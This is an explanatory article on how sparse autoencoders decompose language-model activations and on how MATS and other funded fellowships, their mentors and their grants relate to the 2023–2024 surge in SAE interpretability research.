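# MATS, Other Funded Fellowships and the Sparse Autoencoder Research Surge of 2023 to 2024

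## What sparse autoencoders are and how the fellowships work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces people can understand. Between late 2023 and the end of 2024, SAEs became one of the busiest topics in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of the researchers who took it up were new to the field and came through philanthropically funded training programmes, mainly MATS (the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program). Since 2022, MATS has placed newcomers under experienced researchers for a few months at a time.

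There are two ways to read that history. The creation claim is that no surge of comparable size would have happened without the fellowships. The path claim is that the idea was already spreading from work published in October 2023 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the fellowships only gave newcomers a way to start working on it. Judging between them requires some understanding of the method and of what fellows do during a programme.

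### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, then rewrites that list layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation vector. A single number in the vector, or neuron, is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers who collect the texts that make a neuron fire strongly therefore often find that the texts have nothing in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pythia, a family of public language models. The single dimension that best tracks apostrophes also carries other information, which varies with how strongly the dimension fires.

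The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the text that the model represents, such as being in French. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent several thousand features if their directions overlap a little, but the overlap causes interference, so that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

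In a made-up layer with two neurons and three features, "cats" points along the first neuron, in the direction (1, 0), and "court cases" points along the second, (0, 1). There is no third neuron, so "apostrophes" has to use both and points along (0.6, 0.8). Anyone who studies only the first neuron will see it fire for cats and, less strongly, for apostrophes, and will struggle to say what it is for.

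### How an SAE takes the features apart

If the superposition hypothesis is right, every activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. This is dictionary learning, a problem much older than language models, and an SAE is one way to attack it. The version that Cunningham and colleagues trained works like this:

1. Take an activation vector **x** from the language model.
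2. Encode it. The SAE holds a dictionary **M**, a matrix in which every row is one direction of length 1. It has R times as many rows as **x** has numbers, so at R = 2 a layer of 512 dimensions gets a dictionary of 1,024 entries. The SAE computes how far **x** points along each row, adds a learned offset **b**, and sets anything negative to zero. In symbols, **c** = ReLU(**Mx** + **b**). After training, most of the coefficients in **c** are zero.
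3. Rebuild the vector. Multiply each direction by its coefficient and add up the results: **x̂** = **M**ᵀ**c**.
4. Compute the loss, adjust **M** and **b** to bring it down, and repeat over millions of activation vectors.

The loss is

L(**x**) = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a weight α, chosen by the researcher, times the L1 norm of the coefficients, which here equals their sum. A larger α gives fewer active entries but a rougher reconstruction. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients to match.

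In the toy layer, a text with an apostrophe activates the apostrophe feature with strength 5, so the activation vector is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Suppose the SAE has already learned the three directions, with offsets of −4, −4 and −0.1. The vector's dot products with the three rows are 3, 4 and 5. Adding the offsets gives −1, 0 and 4.9, and setting the negative value to zero gives coefficients of 0, 0 and 4.9. The rebuilt vector is (2.94, 3.92), which misses by 0.06 and 0.08, for a squared error of 0.01. With α = 0.2, the penalty is 0.98 and the loss is 0.99. The last row of the table below shows this result alongside two other ways of coding the same vector.

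| Coefficients (cats, court cases, apostrophes) | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | 0.2 × L1 norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The top row reconstructs the vector perfectly but represents the apostrophe incorrectly, as text about cats and court cases. The method relies on the L1 penalty to give that representation a higher loss than a single active entry. As a side effect, shown in the bottom two rows, the loss is lowest when the coefficient is slightly below the true strength, because the L1 term reduces the size of the coefficients as well as the number that are active.

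A common alternative, described in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), avoids this shrinkage by dropping the L1 term and keeping only the K largest coefficients, with the rest set to zero. With K = 1, the toy SAE would keep the apostrophe entry without shrinking it. *Position* also describes separate matrices for encoding and decoding, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both.

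Training does not label the entries, so someone has to read the texts that activate each one and name what they share. Because a dictionary holds thousands of entries, researchers give much of this work to a language model. The model writes a description based on sample texts, then uses it to predict how strongly the entry will activate on other texts. The entry's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues published the first five entries from one dictionary instead of selecting examples. The entry for the letter "W" and words that begin with it scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and an entry for actions by a subject or object scored −0.11, so its description was useless as a predictor. On average, the entries scored higher than neurons and the results of older methods for splitting up the vector, though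 the advantage shrank towards the last layers of the model being studied.

They also tested whether entries affect what the model does. When they removed an apostrophe entry from the activations, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as expected if that entry helps the model write possessives.

A low loss only means that the dictionary reconstructs the activations well, but its directions may still differ from the ones the model uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues worried that SAEs may capture more of the structure of the dataset than of the network's computation, so they proposed a different training method to avoid this. MATS lists their paper as the work of one of its fellows, Jordan Taylor.

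### Interpretability, mechanistic interpretability and SAE research

Programme statistics usually cover categories broader than SAE research. The broadest is interpretability, which includes any attempt to understand what goes on inside a model, such as training a simple classifier on a model's activations to check whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. In a standard exercise, the researcher gives a model the text "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and tries to trace which components lead it to answer "Bob". SAE research is the part of mechanistic interpretability that involves building the dictionaries, testing them, or using them to explain something else.

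At the symposium that closed the Winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 52% of the talks featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. These figures don't separate out SAE projects, so the SAE share could have been anything up to 37%. Finding the exact share would require checking individual projects and papers.

### A MATS cohort from application to extension phase

MATS opened applications for its fifth cohort, Winter 2023–24, on 20 October 2023, the same month Anthropic's paper came out. (MATS then called its participants "scholars" and now calls them fellows.) Candidates applied to a named mentor, who set selection questions and reviewed the answers. Some questions amounted to small research projects. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability work at Google DeepMind, asked his applicants to spend about ten hours on an open problem in the field and show him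 their progress. MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or 15%, with rates ranging from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor.

MATS had planned to start with two weeks of common training in January, but most fellows went straight into research while attending weekly discussions of AI safety strategy. Nanda's stream (the group of fellows under one mentor or mentor team) had a separate training phase in November and December. It ran remotely for about a month and ended in a research sprint done in pairs. He accepted 30 people into this training and chose 10 of them for the main programme, based mostly on the sprint. Another 14 people attended the training but could not advance to the main programme. The cohort's headcount of 63 includes the 10 who advanced but not the other 34 people who attended the training.

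The research phase ran in Berkeley, California, for about ten weeks, from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Fellows worked full time on a project and met their mentor at least once a week. The median fellow got about two hours of mentor time per week. MATS staff held separate check-ins to keep projects moving. Halfway through, every fellow handed in a research plan in which they named a risk from AI and explained how the project might reduce it. At the end, each fellow gave a ten-minute talk.

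The stipend was $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. At 40 hours a week for ten weeks, that comes to the $12,000 MATS advertised for the whole programme. The charity AI Safety Support paid the stipend, while MATS covered housing, office space and travel, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy and other donors. The summer 2023 rate had been $40 an hour, but MATS cut it after former fellows said they would have come for less. MATS estimated that the saving made room for about 18 more people. Almost half of the cohort were students, and 28% had a PhD or were working towards one.

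Ten weeks is short for a research paper, so fellows did much of the writing in the extension phase, which ran from 1 April to 19 July. Fifty fellows applied and MATS accepted 36, based on their mentor's endorsement, the grade on their research plan and whether they had secured outside funding, typically from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to individual AI safety researchers. Just over half of the 36 moved to a shared office in London, a few stayed in Berkeley and the others worked remotely. All had less of their mentor's time than before. MATS expected them to turn their projects into publications during these months. A paper from the winter cohort could therefore easily be dated summer 2024 or later, which matters when matching publications to cohorts.

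### Other programmes

MATS was the best-known route into the area, but several other programmes ran at the same time, and people moved between them.

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches machine-learning engineering. One chapter covers language models and interpretability, with optional exercises on superposition. Participants get travel and housing but no stipend. They spend only a week on their own research, so ARENA contributed mainly by preparing people for other programmes. It lists MATS and LASR Labs among the places its alumni went next. *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) advertised a round for January 2024 that coincided with the MATS winter programme, so graduates of that round could only have joined later MATS cohorts.

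LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs, formerly AI Safety Hub Labs) puts participants into small teams that each write one paper under a supervisor. In summer 2024 the programme lasted 12 weeks and had teams of four. Participants spent the first week comparing about a dozen possible projects, then stated their preferences. At least one team worked on SAEs and wrote *A is for Absorption* (2024), which studies ways in which SAE entries fail to match clean concepts. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 for the programme.

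The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) requires a much smaller commitment. It describes itself as a volunteer programme, with projects that last about three months and take 5 to 15 hours a week. Its summer 2024 round was entirely online. In the SPAR project *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, bensenberner, danibalcells and colleagues (2024) looked for statistical links between related SAE features, under a supervisor from Apollo Research, a London safety organisation.

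The Astra Fellowship is the one programme on the list whose link to SAE research is doubtful. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offered about 20 people the chance to work there with experienced advisors from January to April 2024. It covered housing and travel and paid a stipend. Astra and MATS advertised four of the same mentors that winter, but none of the four worked mainly on SAEs. The former fellows quoted on Constellation's website went to organisations such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy models under control. A handful of testimonials cannot rule out an SAE project in the cohort, but there is no sign of one.

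Because ARENA graduates went on to both MATS and LASR Labs, adding up the programmes' alumni would count some people twice.

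## Where the idea came from before and alongside Anthropic's October 2023 paper

The path claim starts from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which Anthropic published on 4 October 2023. SAEs had been publicly described as a way to attack superposition about ten months earlier, and a small group outside Anthropic had already written a paper about them. The underlying mathematics is older than any of this work.

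### Sparse coding in brains and in BERT

Cunningham and colleagues cite Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who studied vision, for the general problem of dictionary learning. In the title of a 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field asked whether V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, uses "sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set". A basis set is overcomplete when it has more directions than the vector it describes has dimensions.

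Language researchers later tried the idea on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represented words in older systems. Bricken and colleagues mention that Subramanian and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder for this.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, took the step to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Olshausen was one of the four authors, who worked at Facebook AI Research, UC Berkeley and New York University. They studied BERT, a 12-layer language model, and learned a single dictionary for all its layers. They did not train an autoencoder. For each activation vector **x** and dictionary **Φ**, an iterative algorithm searched for the coefficients **α**, none of them negative, that minimised

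‖**x** − **Φα**‖² + λ‖**α**‖₁

This has the same form as the SAE loss, but Yun's algorithm solves the problem from scratch for every vector, while an SAE learns an encoder that approximates the solution in one pass.

One of the directions they found tracked "left" as a verb meaning to depart. In the lowest layer it was no more active for the verb than for other uses of the word, but by layer 4 its activations for the verb and for other uses were almost separate. A classifier that used only this direction's activation picked out the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another direction responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. None of its 200 strongest examples at layers 4 and 6 fitted that description, but 95.5% of those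 at layer 10 did.

They also edited sentences to check their labels. A direction for runs of adjectives activated at 9.5 on a phrase from a glowing album review. The activation was still 8.2 when they replaced the adjectives with gloomy ones, and zero on an unrelated sentence. So the direction responded more to the grammatical pattern than to the praise.

Yun and colleagues presented this as a visualisation tool, with no link to AI safety. When Cunningham and colleagues surveyed the literature two and a half years later, they found only a limited number of works that had learned such dictionaries from trained models, and named Yun's paper and one other.

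### From superposition to a cheap method

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave interpretability researchers a specific reason to look for more directions than neurons. Anthropic published the work on 14 September 2022, with Harvard as the other affiliation. The authors trained tiny networks on synthetic data so that they knew every feature in advance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, sets out the design. The network squeezes a list of features **x** into a shorter vector **h**, then tries to get the list back:

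**h** = **Wx**,  **x′** = ReLU(**W**ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each feature has a sparsity, which sets how rarely it occurs, and an importance, which sets how much an error on it counts.

The smallest case has two features and a single hidden number. Let **W** = (1, −1) and **b** = 0. If only the first feature is present, **x** = (1, 0) and h = 1. Multiplying back gives (1, −1), and ReLU turns the negative entry into zero, so the network recovers (1, 0) exactly. The second feature alone works the same way with h = −1. If both are present, they cancel to h = 0 and the network loses both. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur in one of every 10,000 inputs. A network that reserved its hidden number for the first feature would miss the second in one of every 100 inputs. Sharing the number therefore loses less when features are rare, but not when they are common.

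In the larger toy networks, the change from separate to shared storage was abrupt, a phase change, and the shared features formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. "Toy Models of Superposition" left open how much of this carries over to real language models and listed three ways forward: build models that have no superposition, use dictionary learning to undo it after training, or combine the two.

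Within three months, a team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, took up the second option. In their December 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge asked whether an SAE finds the true features when those features are already known. The answer was not obvious because a low loss does not guarantee that the SAE has found the right directions, and other researchers working on the problem had also been unsure.

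They made fake activation vectors from random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. After training an SAE on these vectors, they matched each true direction **f** to the most similar learned direction **d** and averaged the similarities:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(**d**ⱼ, **f**ᵢ)

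MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity, and a perfect score is 1. In the made-up layer with cats (1, 0), court cases (0, 1) and apostrophes (0.6, 0.8), a dictionary that held only the first two would get similarities of 1, 1 and 0.8, for an MMCS of 0.93. A dictionary can therefore score high while missing a feature, although the effect is smaller in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly at right angles.

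On the synthetic data, a very simple network, the SAE, was enough to recover almost all the true directions. The L1 weight could vary by nearly a factor of ten without harming the result, and the dictionary could be up to eight times larger than necessary.

The same report had much weaker results on a real language model, a small six-layer transformer. The team had no true features to check against, so it compared dictionaries of different sizes, which should agree if they have all found the right answer. They often disagreed. Even the largest dictionaries used every entry, so the team could not tell how large a dictionary needed to be. It offered a very tentative lower bound of 100,000 features for a model with 256-number vectors, and warned that extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure, because many people read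 too much into it. He also strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on the team's work in January and February 2023, reports plots from a far smaller model that were much closer to those from the fake data.

Conjecture kept its code private but published its result early so that others could build on it. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben each worked on partial replications. A post with open code for the toy experiments appeared on 2 June 2023, and one on small transformers followed on 16 June. By 17 July, 11 weeks before Anthropic's paper, another post had reported that SAE directions beat the alternatives on automated interpretability scores.

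### What Cunningham and colleagues found

The September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues grew out of these posts, and Sharkey supervised it. They used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics card, so a newcomer with one rented card and ten weeks could run the core experiment.

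Scoring the entries took outside help. OpenAI researchers had published the automated method earlier in 2023, and OpenAI gave the team free use of its models. For each direction, GPT-4 wrote the description from five strongly activating text fragments, and GPT-3.5 made the predictions on ten others, five of them strong examples and five random. The team applied the same procedure to 150 directions from each of several sources:

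- the individual dimensions of the vector
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions along which the data vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activity is as far from a bell curve as possible

The SAE's features were easier to interpret than those from other methods in the early layers, but by layer 4 of the smaller model, features from ICA, the next-best method, were just as interpretable. Individual dimensions of the residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions.

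Strongly activating examples are easy to tell apart from random text, which could inflate the scores of every method that finds rarely active directions. When the team scored predictions on random fragments only, all the scores fell considerably. The SAE entries still scored higher than the others, especially in early layers.

Their other main test measured how editing the model's activations changed its output. They took the sentence about Alice and Bob in which the model has to say who got the snack, and replaced Bob with Vanessa in a second version. They then copied coefficients from the Vanessa run into the Bob run, a few at a time, and measured how far the output moved towards the Vanessa answer. Producing a given shift took fewer and smaller edits with SAE coefficients than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from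 sparsity and not just from a learned dictionary.

However, the reconstructions lost a lot of information that the model had been using. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, so this was like going from choosing among 25 equally likely continuations to choosing among 40.

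The method also worked poorly on the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons, because many dictionary entries never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many entries as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, so the usable part would not be overcomplete. When the team varied the L1 weight, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural choice of weight. The team took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

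### What Anthropic added in October

Anthropic's researchers settled on SAEs after trying all three strategies listed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They first lost confidence in building models without superposition, and they explained why with an example. In it, a single neuron can only be on or off, and the text has four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that mixes two features, even without superposition.

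Standard dictionary learning had problems too. It was hard to run on billions of vectors, and the researchers worried that a powerful search algorithm like the one Yun and colleagues used might find features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as the model's own layers, so it seemed less likely to find such features. Trenton Bricken argued for SAEs inside Anthropic and built the first version.

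The two 2023 papers used much the same method on very different scales.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | a one-layer transformer built for the study |
| Activations | mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 numbers) | the MLP layer (512 numbers) |
| Vectors used to train an SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size relative to the vector | 0.5 to 8 times | 1 to 256 times |

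Anthropic's researchers concentrated on one dictionary with 4,096 entries and examined a few of them at length. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron matched it, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second copy of the model, which had started from different random weights, found an almost identical entry.

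Anthropic's researchers chose features for detailed study that were easy to test, so they also rated a random sample of features and neurons. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored them out of 14 without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not guess what the typical neuron represented. Only one person rated the 162 items, but the gap is very large.

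Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction harmed the model's performance 21% as much as deleting the layer would have. With the largest dictionary, that fell to 5.5%. These percentages can't be compared with the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40, because the two teams replaced different parts of different models.

Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the weights of their model and trained an SAE on the scrambled version. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, and they could make little sense of the others, so they concluded that the richer features in the original model came from what it had learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) weakened that argument by finding that the usual quality metrics for SAEs are broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. High automated scores,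 which both 2023 papers relied on heavily, are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The editing experiments are stronger evidence, because an SAE isn't trained on what the model does with its activations afterwards.

Alongside the paper, Anthropic published comments from outside researchers. Neel Nanda had trained an SAE on an openly available one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its entries were interpretable. However, more than half fell into a cluster that almost never activated and that he could not explain. He released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and rough training code, so others could try the method without starting from scratch.

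### Who built on whom, and who paid

It is easy to remember this as Anthropic publishing an idea and newcomers following it. One reader of the Conjecture report did just that, and described the work outside Anthropic as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that the dates ruled this out, and the reader withdrew the remark. Bricken and colleagues were clear about the order themselves. They wrote that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", while Anthropic had been exploring it as one of several options. (They also misremembered Conjecture's six-layer model as having one layer.)

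Independent researchers drew on Anthropic's earlier work on superposition. Sharkey and colleagues open their report with Anthropic's results and present the SAE as a response to them. Cunningham and colleagues rely on *Toy Models of Superposition* for the hypothesis that motivates their project. Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile been running their own dictionary learning experiments on toy problems, so the claim that they copied the method from independent researchers is no more accurate than the reverse.

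The groups also read each other's drafts. Bricken commented on Conjecture's interim report before it came out, and by June 2023 he had replicated its toy result at Anthropic. Jermyn gave feedback on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Everyone who wrote that paper except Sharkey then commented on Anthropic's, as did Olshausen. Given these exchanges, neither paper was an independent discovery of the method. Sharkey, who had reason to claim more, estimates that the interim report saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months.

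Philanthropic money already supported this work before October 2023, but most of it did not come through a fellowship. Cunningham and colleagues list four affiliations: EleutherAI (an open research group), MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. Only Cunningham gave MATS as an affiliation. The acknowledgements describe him as "greatly helped by the MATS program", with funding from AI Safety Support. The LTFF supported Logan Smith, listed as Logan Riggs on the first version, and Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied EleutherAI with computing power. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had done the earlier work as part of Conjecture's research, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had only Anthropic authors.

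The paper by Cunningham and colleagues could be counted twice in a tally of fellows' papers, because it is also cited under Huben, the first author of the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. It first appeared before the winter cohort, whose applicants could read both it and *Towards Monosemanticity* before they chose a mentor.

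## How funders and organisers chose which mentors received fellows

Candidates applied to MATS under a named mentor, so a research area without a mentor got no fellows. Funders supplied the money, and the programme's leaders, called the MATS Executive, chose the mentors and decided how many fellows each could take. The mentors then selected their fellows. Fellows could end up working on sparse autoencoders without funders or the Executive choosing the topic, because a mentor they continued to support could later take up the method.

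MATS opened applications for its winter cohort only 16 days after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, so it had probably chosen most of its mentors before the paper came out. The paper also can't be why MATS recruited Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, the two mentors with the clearest early interest in SAEs. In a review of the Summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) list both among ten mentors who had returned from the previous winter. Sharkey's team had published its SAE report in December 2022, so MATS could have counted that work in his favour when it chose mentors for the summer.

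### Who paid, and what they said they were paying for

Open Philanthropy gave far more than any other funder whose contributions can be totalled. For the summer cohort, MATS also thanked the Speculation Grantors of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another source of grants for AI safety. For the winter cohort, it thanked Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and donors on Manifund, a website where people fund projects directly. It did not say how much DALHAP gave. AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, mostly passed on money that Open Philanthropy had given it for that purpose.

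Open Philanthropy's support also predates the surge. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) records $1,538,000 for the third cohort, in which Nanda and Sharkey were already mentors. (Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.)

Open Philanthropy gave only brief reasons for its grants. Each announcement describes MATS as a programme of talks, workshops and mentored research, then names the part of Open Philanthropy's work that the grant belongs to. For the summer cohort, Open Philanthropy placed its grants to AI Safety Support under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. It placed a separate grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that worked with AI Safety Support on MATS, under risks from advanced AI. The grants for the sixth and seventh cohorts were split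 in the same way. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists the money as "capacity building", while *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists it under AI risk. So at least part of the money was for training people, whatever they went on to study.

The summer 2023 announcements say that MATS offered mentorship in "the field of AI alignment". In Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023), this became "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance". The new wording is a poor guide to what the money bought, because it also lists governance, and MATS said after the winter cohort that it had historically focused on technical research to the exclusion of governance. None of these announcements mentions SAEs or a particular mentor.

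Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) says the last grant in the table below would let up to 10 mentors and fellows continue their research.

| For | Recipient | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS (November 2023) | BERI | $2,641,368 | Good Ventures |
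| Winter 2023–24 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
| Extension (October 2024) | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Good Ventures |

These grants come to about $11.5 million. The winter grant to AI Safety Support is close to the $756,000 that 63 stipends of $12,000 would cost, which fits the charity's role. The BERI money is harder to match to people. On its Manifund page, MATS mentioned an Open Philanthropy grant that covered 12 months of running costs but not another cohort. Dividing a year's grants by the number of fellows could therefore give a misleading cost per fellow.

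Manifund's donors gave much less, about $190,000. MATS said their donations paid for 8.5 additional fellows in the winter cohort at $22,400 each, or 13% of the 63 fellows. MATS's Manifund page also listed seven recent papers that included research by previously funded fellows, including the SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Tristan Hume's donation

MATS thanked "many" Manifund donors for the winter cohort but singled out one, Tristan Hume. He was a regrantor, meaning Manifund gave him a budget and let him choose which projects to fund. Manifund launched the scheme with about $2 million to distribute and promised to publish the size of every grant and the regrantor's explanation.

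Hume also worked at Anthropic. According to his CV, he joined on 7 February 2022 to work on interpretability research and tools for language models. He is a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which came out that September, and Manifund listed him as "Interpretability at Anthropic". Anthropic's work had made the case for undoing superposition, and Hume helped pay for a cohort in which some fellows tried to do it.

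Hume's published reasons, which he gave on Manifund, were that he had been impressed by the people he met when he visited MATS and by those who had come through it. He gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research at MATS had "helped inform the Anthropic interpretability team's strategy" and who then co-founded Apollo Research. Hume did not mention SAEs or any of the winter mentors.

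The donation links Anthropic's interpretability team to MATS, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's research agenda reached the fellows through funding. Hume could help make the cohort larger, but the MATS Executive chose the mentors. All of Manifund's donors together paid for about one fellow in eight.

Other people held several of these roles at once. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, mentored in both the summer and winter cohorts and was a Manifund regrantor. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) describes how Hume, Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch coordinated a $310,000 grant to Apollo Research, Manifund's largest at the time. As a mentor, funder and potential colleague, Hubinger could therefore affect what newcomers worked on.

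### How MATS chose mentors

MATS asked potential mentors to submit an expression of interest, which its Executive then reviewed. The aim was a portfolio of research bets, so that some would succeed even if others failed. A mentor's value therefore depended on who else was on the list, since a second mentor in an area might strengthen the first one's work or merely duplicate it.

MATS dealt with this by simplifying. It concentrated on the next programme and did not hold back much money for later ones, because the applicants it narrowly rejected were generally talented and another place would go to good use. It also chose mentors first and then let them choose fellows. For the winter cohort, the Executive relied chiefly on six questions about each potential mentor:

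1. How much would more work on this agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much would MATS learn by trying it, and could it open up a new approach if the field needed one?
4. How much research and mentoring experience does the person have?
5. How would the person spend the time without MATS?
6. How would supporting this mentor and their fellows shape ideas and talent across AI safety?

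Rocket and colleagues show that the summer list was the same except that it lacked the question about trusted experts. Adding that question probably made established reputations count for more, since experts can more easily judge researchers whose work they know. MATS similarly told donors that it chose mentors with either a proven record of high-quality research or strong endorsements from other alignment researchers. The question about exploration instead favours agendas that few people have tried.

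The list has no weights, so it doesn't show which answers won a mentor a place. Nanda gave some evidence on the fifth question in a comment on MATS's Manifund page, where he wrote that he had mentored many more people through MATS than he would have on his own. A mentor with a ready supply of students or new employees would have scored lower, because MATS thought it added less for such mentors. In the winter survey, 74% of the mentors who answered said that mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS.

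Funders had an indirect role in mentor selection. MATS gave two reasons for choosing mentors before fellows. The main one was that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. The other was that the number of fellows depended on MATS's funding, which was "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program". If a list of mentors appealed to funders, MATS could therefore afford more fellows for those mentors.

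Before Summer 2024, MATS told donors that it had announced some mentors and hoped to announce more once it had confirmed additional funding, which fits that account. Money therefore affected how many mentors took part, but the statement doesn't show that MATS picked mentors to please its funders, or that funders were especially keen on mechanistic interpretability.

### How MATS divided the places

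The Executive then decided how many fellows each mentor should get. Money was short in both cohorts, and most winter mentors received fewer places than they had asked for. MATS allocated places by marginal value, meaning the good it expected from one more fellow with a particular mentor.

In an invented example of the rule, an experienced mentor's first five fellows are worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 5, while a new mentor's first two are worth 6 and 3. If MATS has four places, the experienced mentor gets all of them. A fifth would go to the new mentor, because 6 is more than 5, and a sixth to the experienced mentor. MATS said, for example, that it might give an experienced mentor four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but that a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

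MATS had no such numbers for its mentors. Rocket and colleagues say the summer allocation was based on the Executive's "sense of marginal value". Mentors also capped how many people they would take, though two exceeded their caps in the winter. MATS said on its Manifund page that it also tended to limit places under less engaged mentors unless the applicants seemed especially self-directed. A place could also stay empty, as happened in the summer when one mentor found no applicant good enough.

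In the invented example, a tight budget favours the established mentor, because the new one gets no fellows until the fifth place is funded. Scarce money did not keep new mentors out of the real winter cohort, where 16 of the 23 mentors had never mentored for MATS before. That cohort had 63 fellows, compared with 60 for the summer's 15 mentors.

It also did not stop one stream from becoming large. Ten of the 63 winter fellows (16%) worked under Nanda. The other 53 were spread over 22 mentors, an average of about 2.4 each, though this is only a rough guide because some mentors worked as a team.

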